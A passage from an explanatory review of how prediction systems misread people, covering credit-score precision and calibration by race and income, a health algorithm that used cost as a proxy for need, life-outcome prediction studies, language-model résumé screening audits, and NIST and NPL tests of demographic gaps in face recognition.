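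A past default is also a different problem from a lack of data. People who have all defaulted before are alike on the most useful predictor, so they are harder to rank against one another with any score. Blattner and Nelson warn that adding up AUCs across types of file is only an approximation.

The other half of the accuracy gap lies mostly in files with no past default, where the score has to predict the first one. The researchers tested whether payday loans, which lenders do not report to the main bureaus, could explain this, but adding data on these loans did not shrink the gap. They think it more likely that minority and low-income households have less steady incomes, so more of their defaults follow from events that no credit file could predict. If so, these applicants' defaults would be harder to predict even with a long and complete borrowing history.

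### What equally precise scores would change

Blattner and Nelson made a second estimate of rejected applicants' risk using the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Regulators examine each bank's record under the Act at fixed intervals, and banks approve more loans in those areas shortly before an examination. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. If an examination leads to ten more loans and three more defaults, the default rate among these borderline applicants is 30%.

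The actual estimates for refinancing loans were 6.9% for borderline minority borrowers, compared with a minority average of 5.5%, and 6.3% for other borderline borrowers, compared with an average of 4.2%. A lender whose information was useless would find borderline borrowers no riskier than average ones, so the gap between borderline and average borrowers shows how much the lender knows. Combining these rates with other data, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. They then simulated a market in which both groups' scores were equally precise.

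| | Minority, actual precision | Minority, equal precision | Low income, actual precision | Low income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Shortfall from the comparison group | 17.1 points | 9.1 points | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Good risks among those refused | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Bad risks among those approved | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

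According to the paper's summary, equal precision could cut disparities in approval by about half. That holds for minority applicants but not for low-income applicants, whose approval rate rises by less than a percentage point. Noise had been helping some low-income applicants who were bad risks, and a more precise score removes that advantage. The share of good risks among refused low-income applicants even rises. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because examinations changed lending to this group less reliably.

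The simulation assumes that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and break even on average, and it ignores interest rates. Another run is relevant to full automation because lenders used the credit score alone, without other information such as the size of the deposit or what a loan officer had learned. In that run, the difference in wrongful refusals between low-income and other applicants grew from 3.0 to 8.9 percentage points.

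All these figures come from the paper's May 2021 version. *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit* cites a 2024 revision, still as a working paper.

### Two opposite biases in the same score

Bakker and colleagues tested a newer score, VantageScore 4.0, on the general population and found that the direction of its bias depends on how bias is defined.

A calibration test compares the outcomes of people with the same score. Bakker and colleagues found that, among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people, 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. The share was 54% for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes and 43% for those whose parents were in the top fifth. The score therefore makes Black borrowers and borrowers from poor families look safer, on average, than they are. Using race to correct this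 would widen the average gap between Black and white scores from about 100 points to 130.

The other definition, balance, compares people who later behave the same way. In the 2025 version, Bakker and colleagues found that among people with no serious late payment over the next four years, Black people had started with scores 70 points lower on average than white people. The difference was much smaller among people with no late payment at all between 1997 and 2020. At age 35, Black people in this group had an average score of 773, compared with 788 for white people.

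Even a perfectly calibrated score can be unbalanced, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 10% of those with a high score default and 60% of those with a low score do. Group A has 80 high scorers and group B has 40.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who repay | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, people with a low score | 8 (10%) | 24 (40%) |

A given score indicates the same chance of repayment in both groups, yet a reliable payer in group B is four times as likely to get a low score. When groups repay at different rates, no score can satisfy both calibration and balance unless it predicts perfectly. Calibration is the natural test for a lender who wants to know the risk of the next loan, but balance is closer to what a borrower who has always paid on time would complain about.

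The two research teams also disagree about how to interpret poor calibration. Blattner and Nelson found it in their mortgage data too, but their simulations showed that noise alone could produce it when groups differ in true risk. Among borderline borrowers, minority and other borrowers defaulted at similar rates, and Bakker and colleagues suggest that mortgage lenders use other information to make up for the score's errors.

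The way researchers measure race also affects how much bias they find. VantageScore's own study found no such bias in the newer score, but it inferred each person's race from the racial make-up of their postal district. When Bakker and colleagues used the same method, most of the bias disappeared from their data too. Blattner and Nelson used names and smaller areas, which is more precise, but any misclassification would still tend to make their groups look more alike than they are.

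Support for the thin-record explanation is mixed. Calibration is worst for people in their early twenties, who have the shortest files. At 25, Black borrowers are 23% more likely to fall seriously behind than white borrowers with the same score. This fits the signal model, in which a lender learns more from a person's group when the file contains less information. However, the difference narrows by age 30 and then remains stable for life, which short files cannot explain. The researchers used age as a proxy for how much a file contained and did not compare thin and thick files directly.

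Thin records explain even less of the difference in average scores. Late payments explain about 65% of the difference between Black and white Americans, while the age and type of a person's first account add almost nothing. By 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of white Americans had a recent debt at least 90 days overdue, most often an unpaid phone or utility bill. Differences in income and wealth explain at most about a third of this gap. A low score that reflects missed payments may be evidence of hardship but is not necessarily a misreading of the file.

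The two explanations may also reinforce each other. Blattner and Nelson point out that people who are refused credit have fewer chances to build a record. An early refusal, perhaps because of an unpaid phone bill at 22, can therefore leave them with a thinner file when they next apply.

### When spending stands in for illness

A credit file records missed payments, which are close to what a lender wants to predict. Medical databases often lack a direct measure of what a hospital wants to know, so developers use a proxy label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had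 trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's care.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, set at the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results showed the same pattern, so the finding does not depend only on doctors' diagnoses.

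The program treated low spending as a sign of good health, but Black patients had received less care than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and so cost about $1,800 a year less. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be enrolled, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those enrolled automatically, instead of 17.7%. Their share of the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large when the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs.

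More complete records would not have solved this problem, since a perfect account of spending would still show less spending on Black patients. The study recorded each patient's group but did not measure how sparse the records were, so it cannot show whether the patients with the thinnest records fared worst, though that seems likely. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has few insurance claims and low costs, so this program would rate that patient as healthy, whereas a lender usually treats a nearly empty file with suspicion.

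### Incomplete and scattered medical records

Missing entries in a medical record are rarely random, because doctors order tests when they are worried. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 laboratory tests at two hospitals in Boston. For 233 of them, the fact that a doctor had ordered the test helped predict whether the patient would survive, whatever the result. A model can therefore learn that a patient without a test is probably well. That inference is reasonable if a doctor saw no need for the test, but not if the patient could not get an appointment. The study did not set out to compare errors between groups of patients.

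Records also become incomplete when people use several hospitals. In *Impact of longitudinal data-completeness of electronic health record data on risk score misclassification* (2022), Jin, Schneeweiss and colleagues calculated older patients' risk scores from the records of one hospital network. They then recalculated the scores after adding claims from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. These claims also cover care outside the network. The two sets of scores differed more for patients who received more of their care elsewhere. This is direct evidence that scattered records lead to misreadings, even of patients who may have had plenty of medical care.

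*Mining for equitable health*, by Getzen, Ungar and colleagues (2023), comes closer to showing an overlap with accuracy gaps between groups. The researchers deleted entries from intensive-care records in patterns meant to resemble real gaps, then tested how well models could still predict disease. Accuracy fell more for groups that tend to have less access to healthcare or to seek less of it. Because the researchers created the gaps themselves, the study shows how missing entries can affect predictions, but not how often models misread real patients in each group.

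### People missing from linked records

Large linked datasets can show how common thin records are and how closely they correlate with race or income, but only for people who already have records at several institutions. Everyone in Blattner and Nelson's sample had a credit file and had applied for a mortgage. The patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study were already in a hospital's care.

Even Bakker and colleagues' far broader sample includes only people with Social Security numbers, which excludes most undocumented immigrants. The 2010 census missed about 5% of people living in US households. Among those it counted, the Census Bureau could link 92% of white people to other records, but only 88% of Black people and 80% of Hispanic people.

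These losses are unlikely to be random. At age 30, 91% of the whole sample had a credit file, compared with 96% of those who appeared in the 2010 census. Some of the people missing from the census may have moved abroad, but the comparison suggests that people missing from one database are more likely to be missing from another. In the 2025 version, Bakker and colleagues knew the race of only 82% of people born between 1978 and 1985, so their comparisons by race leave out many of the people with the fewest records.

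The CFPB's subtraction does not require a link between databases, but it undercounts residents without credit files. Some files belong to people whom the census does not count, such as emigrants, and each of these files cancels out a resident who has none. This is probably why the CFPB's figure of 2.7% is so much lower than the 8 or 9% of people in their thirties for whom Bakker and colleagues found no file. The subtraction also gives only a total, not the names, ages or incomes of the people it counts.

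## Tests on unusual life histories: outcome prediction and résumé screening

A credit or hospital file covers one part of a person's life. Sociologists have tested predictions from much fuller records, which follow people through family, school, work and illness for years. Most of these predictions have been poor, which suggests that limited records are not the main reason software misreads people. Disadvantage or an unusual past explains only some of the failures.

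### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

The best-known test used the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers spoke to the families when each child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary and reading.

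*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how families were faring when their child was 15. The competition began before outside researchers had seen the data from that age. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9, and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict six outcomes for the rest: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

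The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means doing no better than predicting the training-data average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average when R² is 0.2, and about 2.5% smaller when it is 0.05.

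The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four facts: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this benchmark, and many were less accurate. Although the teams used different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method.

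The hardest cases tended to be those with outcomes far from the average, such as children with very high or very low grades. A model that has learned little gives nearly everybody a prediction near the average, so it makes a large error for anyone far from it. The effect is strongest for yes-or-no outcomes. If a model gives every family a 10% chance of eviction, its squared error is 0.81 for a family that is evicted and 0.01 for one that isn't. The evicted families have all the large errors even though the model treated every family the same, so a large error doesn't necessarily mean that a family is hard for any software to read.

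In the tests on eviction and job loss, the badly predicted families had, almost by definition, suffered a misfortune. In the test on grades, they included outstanding pupils as well as struggling ones. Salganik and colleagues describe the hard cases by their outcomes rather than by race or income. An unusual outcome is different from an unusual record, since a child with an ordinary record can get unusual grades.

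Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, they used half of the same families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average.

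A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Even for these, the complicated models found few hidden patterns. For example, a model that used only a child's sex and relative height at age 9 predicted height at 15 almost equally well. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and note that newer models, pretrained on many other tables of data, might do better. They compared outcomes rather than people, so their results don't show for whom the predictions were least accurate.

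### What the records had missed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They focused on the children's grades, for which the best R² had been 0.19. An earlier working paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), describes the plan to interview 45 families in three cities. Eighteen of them had the largest errors, in either direction, among children with low, middling or high predicted grades. The researchers drew the other 27 at random from families with grades below, near or above the prediction. The main interviewer for each family did not know the predicted or actual grades, and so was less tempted to look for a story that fitted them.

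The table shows three of the children, under invented names. Grades run from 1 to 4.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent one term of online school in the basement, often playing video games |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the survey could express |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and her relatives kept her in school while her mother was in trouble |

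Charles's bad term came after the last survey the models could use. Another girl, Bella, had been a happy child in a stable home, but after that survey her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. In Lola's case, the help existed while the researchers were collecting data, but no question covered it. When asked how close she felt to her mother, Hennessey chose the lowest of four options, which children with much milder troubles would also have chosen.

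Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

total error = variation among people with identical records + (prediction − true average for those people)²

with both terms averaged over everyone. They call the first part irreducible error, which is noise in Chen and colleagues' terms. Even if many children had given the same 12,942 answers as Charles, their grades would have differed. The second part, learning error, combines bias and variance.

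Prediction error is "irreducible" only for a particular set of questions. If the survey had asked about helpful neighbours, a model might have predicted Lola's grades better. But each new question also gives the model more to learn. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables, a model that considered them singly and in pairs would have to estimate 500,500 weights from 2,121 children. The interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have improved predictions for most children.

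Interviews cannot measure how much each part contributes to the total error, and explanations given after the event can be too simple. Some children lose a parent and keep their grades up, so the death of Bella's father may not be the whole explanation. The interviews do show that even an extensive record can omit important facts, since these children took part in one of the most detailed surveys of family life.

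The cases show no simple link between disadvantage and the model's errors. Hennessey's home life was very hard, yet the model overestimated how well she would do. It underestimated Lola, whose mother was involved in illegal activities. Charles had a bad term for an ordinary reason. The 40 interviews could not establish whether outcomes were harder to predict for poorer children, because the researchers selected families by the size of the model's error.

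### Predictions from national registers

Government registers in Denmark and the Netherlands cover millions of people, so models trained on them should have less learning error. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) presents life2vec, a model built from Danish records of work, income, residence and hospital visits between 2008 and 2015. The model turns each life into a sequence of events and processes it much as a language model processes a text. In predicting which people aged 35 to 55 would die in the next four years, life2vec scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.37 for the next-best model.

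Accuracy was about the same for people with short and long records, which seems to count against the thin-record explanation. But it was higher for people with more health events. Monthly salary entries make a record longer while indicating little about the risk of death, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much useful information a record contains. Accuracy was also higher for women and for younger people. Women's outcomes might have been easier to predict because women had more health events, but the study reports the two comparisons separately.

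Savcisens and colleagues excluded the people with the thinnest records by requiring at least 12 work or income records in 2015, roughly one a month. They also replaced rare codes with a general marker for "unknown", which removes some of the one-off details that a model would have to memorise under Feldman's theory. Country of origin had only two values, Denmark and elsewhere. Sune Lehmann, one of the model's developers, told Scientific American in *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* that some groups are less likely to have extensive health and employment records.

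Some of the missed deaths had little to do with thin files or social position. The researchers looked at the five people who died despite having records most like those of the safest group. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack.

In the Netherlands, 147 researchers competed to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used population registers, which supplied training data on about 4 million people. Others used a household survey, with known outcomes for only 987 people in the training set. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the best model trained on each data source.

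| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new parents the model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes these figures hard to compare directly. When Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error. Its main advantage was that the survey asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people improved its predictions very little.

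The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents. If each had missed 36%, as the best one did, and their errors had been independent, the five would have missed only 0.6% in common. So some people were consistently hard to predict, as in the Fragile Families Challenge. Sivak and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including small subgroups, chance, and missing facts about migrants, such as their education. The one they demonstrate is timing. The best model identified most of the people who had a child early in 2021, many of whom must have been expecting when the data ended, but it missed a growing share of those whose child came later.

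Chance also played a part. Sivak and colleagues simulated a model that had all the relevant information about people's age, partnership and intentions. Because conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure vary randomly, it still missed between 2% and 17% of new parents, depending on how many births were due to failed contraception. The best survey model missed 34%, so better data or methods might prevent some of the other misses. People missed by chance, such as a couple who took two years to conceive, need not be disadvantaged or have unusual records.

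Accuracy also varies with age. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on life histories from long-running surveys. For 35.3% of people, the model correctly predicted both the next major event and the age when it happened. It was less accurate for ages 20 to 30, when many events come close together. People in their early twenties also had the worst-calibrated credit scores in Bakker and colleagues' data.

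Registers can also be wrong about people who move between countries. *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size and dynamics* (2026) notes that Swedish registers often miss departures, especially among mobile groups, and studies foreign-born residents for this reason. An emigrant whose departure went unrecorded could appear to be a resident with no job, income or medical care. A model trained on the register would then learn false patterns about immigrants who still live in Sweden but have few records.

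### Lifespan and social groups

The clearest link between poor prediction and disadvantage comes from American data on lifespan. *Individual-Level Mortality Predictions* (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, 2026) summarises a test of twelve models with more than 150 predictors from a large survey of older Americans. Traditional statistical models and machine learning models performed about equally well, and both were less accurate for men, non-Hispanic Black people and people with little education.

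People in these groups were also less accurate when they estimated their own lifespans. Noise is therefore a likely cause, since they presumably knew things about their lives that the survey had not recorded. The comparison includes men, who are not a marginalised group, and it sorts people by group membership rather than by how sparse or unusual their answers were.

A difference between groups may also reveal little about any one person. Breen and Seltzer, in *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, linked census and death records for American men born in 1910. Social characteristics explained less than 2% of the variation in how long the men lived, although average life expectancy differs greatly between social groups in the United States. For example, if two equally large groups differ by three years in average lifespan, and lifespans within each group have a standard deviation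 of 12 years, group membership explains only 1.5% of the variation. The three-year gap would matter to an insurer but would barely help predict when any one man will die.

### Changing one line of a résumé

Software that screens résumés may correctly identify a career gap or a foreign degree and then rank the applicant lower because of it. Researchers can measure this by submitting two versions of a résumé that differ only in that detail.

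Many such experiments change only the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of language models that used 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each job, the researchers created four pairs of fictitious applicants. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but their names differed. The researchers held life history constant to isolate the effect of the racial group that a name suggests.

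In an earlier experiment, reported in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Glazko, Mankoff and colleagues added an award and other honours connected with disability to versions of a student's CV. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, compare each enhanced version with the original for a research job. GPT-4 ranked the enhanced version first in only about a quarter of 60 comparisons, although the enhanced versions listed more achievements. The experiment used only one student's CV and one job, which limits the conclusions it can support, and current models are several generations newer.

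Researchers who repeat such a test need to know how much a rating changes for trivial reasons. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) finds, as its title indicates, that presentation can affect a screening model's output even when the applicant's competence is unchanged. If rewording a résumé moves its rating by half a point, a half-point drop after adding a career gap is weak evidence that the model penalizes gaps.

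Newer models seem to give favourable answers about candidates with career gaps when researchers ask in general terms. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on the statement that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well as one without, and on the opposite statement. All ten leaned overall towards equal performance. Three were less consistent, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, which leaned slightly the other way on the first statement. However, a model that gives a favourable general answer might still rate a résumé with a gap lower.

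### Error and penalty

An experiment can measure a penalty, which is how much an applicant's rating falls when the résumé shows, for example, two years without work. This doesn't require any information on the applicant's ability. Measuring an error requires data on people after employers hire them, because an error is the difference between the rating and how well the person would actually do the job.

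Suppose a two-year gap lowers a rating by 0.8 points. If people with such gaps perform as well as others, the whole penalty is error. If they perform 0.8 points worse on average, the penalty is right for the group but may be wrong for a nurse who spent two years caring for her father and kept up her skills. *BiasLab* found no published study that directly establishes how people with gaps perform once hired, so nobody can say how much of a gap penalty is error. Like mortgage lenders, employers never see how rejected applicants would have done. Blattner and Nelson used mortgage applicants' other debts to get around this problem, but employers have no obvious equivalent.

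It is even harder to tell whether a model is misreading a foreign qualification or penalizing it. A model that has seen few graduates of a university may fall back on an average for foreign universities, as the lender in the signal model does when a file is thin. Or it may have learned to mark foreign degrees down. Swapping the university's name would reveal a lower rating in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them by comparing the ratings for well-known and obscure universities in the same country.

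Experiments can also show whether a penalty is larger for one group, but only if they vary both the life history and the group. The ratings below are invented.

| Résumé | Name more common among white Americans | Name more common among Black Americans |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Two-year gap | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Penalty for the gap | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Changing only the names on résumés without gaps would show a difference of 0.2 points, and adding gaps only to the résumés in the first column would show a penalty of 0.8. Neither test would show that a gap lowers the Black applicant's score by an extra 0.6 points.

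### Automatic filters for career gaps

Some employers reject people with employment gaps before any person or model compares their abilities. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Nearly half of the companies filtered out applicants with a gap of more than six months. The survey predates the spread of language models in recruitment, so this practice may have changed. For highly skilled jobs, 88% of employers agreed that their systems rejected qualified candidates who did not match the exact criteria in the job description.

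A filter of this kind relies on the assumption that suitable applicants have worked continuously, much as Australia's welfare agency assumed steady earnings when it averaged people's incomes over a year. The filter can therefore reject a good worker even when it measures a gap correctly. It also does not distinguish between gaps due to prison, illness, unemployment and caring for a child, so an employer that has decided not to ask about criminal records may still exclude former prisoners, along with many parents. Mothers are more likely than fathers to have taken long leave, so the filter probably rejects more women for that reason, but the survey of employers did not count the applicants the filters rejected.

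## Controlled tests of face recognition

Testers of face recognition know in advance whether two photographs show the same person, whereas nobody learns how a rejected job applicant would have performed. Laboratories can therefore run millions of comparisons, count false positives and false negatives separately, and repeat the test on each new version of the software. Most have sorted the results by demographic group, but far fewer have asked whether particular people are hard to recognise regardless of their group.

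### From a photograph to a match

When the childminder's loan app compares her selfie with her driving licence, the software finds the face in each picture, then crops and straightens it. A neural network converts each face into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture what distinguishes that face from others. The software then computes a score for how similar the two vectors are. If the score reaches the threshold, the app treats the pictures as showing the same person.

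The network has usually never processed a photograph of the childminder. Developers train it on pairs of other people's photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. They adjust the network's parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person score higher and pictures of different people score lower. The result depends on whose faces are in the training data. In the report's extreme example, a network trained on photographs that included only one Black person would probably associate dark skin with that person, and would be poor at telling Black people apart.

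A false negative happens when two pictures of the same person get a low score, perhaps because she has aged, turned her head or been photographed in dim light. A false positive happens when two different people's vectors are very similar. The score is not a probability, and each developer uses its own scale, so a threshold of 0.8 in one product is not equivalent to 0.8 in another.

The childminder's app does one-to-one matching, which compares two pictures. In a one-to-many search, the software compares one picture with every face in a database, and each face is another chance of a false match. If f is the chance that photographs of two different people match, and the database holds N people, the chance of at least one false match is

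1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, or roughly N × f when that number is small

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested hundreds of face recognition systems. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a casino that has photographs of 500 known cheats and uses software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. Each search has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so if 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino will flag about five innocent visitors. With a million faces in the database, the same software would produce a false match in about 63% of searches. Operators of large databases usually raise the similarity score required for a match, which makes the system miss more true matches.

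Not all software follows this formula. Some developers adjust each score according to how the picture compares with the rest of the database, and others use an index that avoids most of the comparisons. In some of these systems, the rate of false positives stays roughly constant as the database grows.

Police investigators often use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, and an officer looks through them. If the person in the picture is not in the database, all 50 are wrong.

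The best systems are now very accurate with good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in March 2026 the leading system missed one in 500 true matches between police mugshots, at a threshold that would falsely match one in a million pairs of strangers. When kiosk pictures were compared with visa photographs, the miss rate was about 18 times as high, or roughly one in 30. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes how Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, even from a photograph taken ten years later in full profile.

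### Gender Shades and NIST's 2019 tests

Much of the public concern about bias in face recognition goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The study did not test face recognition, which compares two pictures rather than sorting one into categories that developers have chosen. Errors in one task are therefore weak evidence about the other.

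In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested whether face recognition had a similar problem. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so for the other photographs they used country of birth instead, choosing countries with little long-distance immigration.

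*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019) reports that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In photographs from immigration applications, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women's rates were two to five times men's, and children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

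Which groups had more false negatives, or missed matches, depended on the photographs. On the mugshots, the software missed fewer matches for Black people than for any other group. On the pictures taken more hastily at border crossings, it missed more for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A study that reports only missed matches could therefore show either no disadvantage for Black people or a clear one, and would leave out the much larger differences in false positives.

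Grother and colleagues also criticise the common research method of adjusting the threshold separately for each group until false positives are equally frequent, then comparing only the misses. Real systems nearly always apply one threshold to everybody, so this method hides the main difference between groups, which is in false positives.

Exceptions included several algorithms developed in China, which had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Some one-to-many systems, including one from the French company Idemia and a very accurate one from NEC of Japan, had no detectable differences in false positives between groups.

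### More recent figures and objections to them

NIST has continued these tests, and its *FRTE Demographics* explains how it measures false positives in one-to-one matching. Each comparison uses good portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three pairs in 100,000 match overall. The Federation of American Scientists analysed the March 2025 results for the ten most accurate systems. On average, the false positive rate for West Africans was about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. The rate for women was 4.6 times that for men, and the rate for people over 65 was 2.9 times that for people aged 20 to 35.

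The most extreme figure comes from the best system, which wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65 and one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The Federation gives the exact ratio as 358 and lists several reasons for caution, which affect the figures to different degrees.

Narrow groups contain fewer people, so their error rates are uncertain, and dividing one uncertain rate by another increases the uncertainty. This is a good reason not to rely on the ratio of 358. It matters much less for the ratio of 23, which combines results from ten systems, both sexes and five age groups.

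Wrong names on photographs can also make a correct match look like a false positive, because one person may be in the records under two names. These labelling errors may be more common in some countries, but they are unlikely to explain a large gap in one-to-one tests. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people in a group have a second record under another name. If testers choose pairs at random, only about two pairs in a million will show the same person twice, far fewer than one in 50. The problem is serious in a one-to-many search, where a person with a second record would match it almost every time. If 1% of the people searched had one, about 1% of searches would look like false positives. Grother names label errors, along with twins and siblings, as a cause of high scores between supposedly different people in searches of 12 million mugshots.

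Photographs from different countries may also differ in their cameras and lighting. NIST's data cannot rule this out, but a British test in which everyone was photographed with the same equipment also found large accuracy gaps between demographic groups.

The last objection rests on a figure from Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, who told the Federation that racial groups differ in practice by a factor of about 1.5. That may be true of his company's product, since NIST has found that some systems have small gaps. But he gave the figure in a personal communication, without published data, so it is a poor reason to discard a measurement of ten systems.

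Relative gaps in error rates between demographic groups have shrunk for some companies' algorithms but not others. Of eight companies with at least four versions in NIST's tests, Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced the ratios between groups for region, sex and age, while SenseTime's ratios had grown. The other four had mixed results. Overall error rates fell in the same period, so the gaps in percentage points have mostly narrowed.

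In a one-to-many search, false match rates multiply with the size of the database, so it matters whether strangers match once in 15,000 comparisons or once in 1,000. NIST measured false matches directly by running 858,098 searches of a database of about 350,000 people. It set each threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women gave a false match. In one example, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, and in another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

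The first two ratios partly reflect who was in the database. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. Most false matches are between people of the same sex and region, so an East Asian woman had far more chances to be falsely matched. Dividing each rate by the number of women in that group, as NIST suggests, lowers the 200 to about 60 and raises the 19 to about 50, which makes the two gaps nearly the same size.

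Suppliers have begun to advertise their results on this measure. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it was in the top tier for fairness in false positives and first in several accuracy rankings.

### A test of British police software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of version 5.5 of Cognitec's face recognition software, which searches Britain's Police National Database. The results came out in December 2025. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. It added about 180,000 custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

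The photographs of each volunteer included a standard custody pose, indoor and outdoor snapshots, and selfies. With no threshold set, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own picture removed, so any match was false. The table gives both kinds of result at three thresholds.

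| Group | False positives at 0.8 | At 0.85 | At 0.9 | True matches found at 0.8 | At 0.85 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

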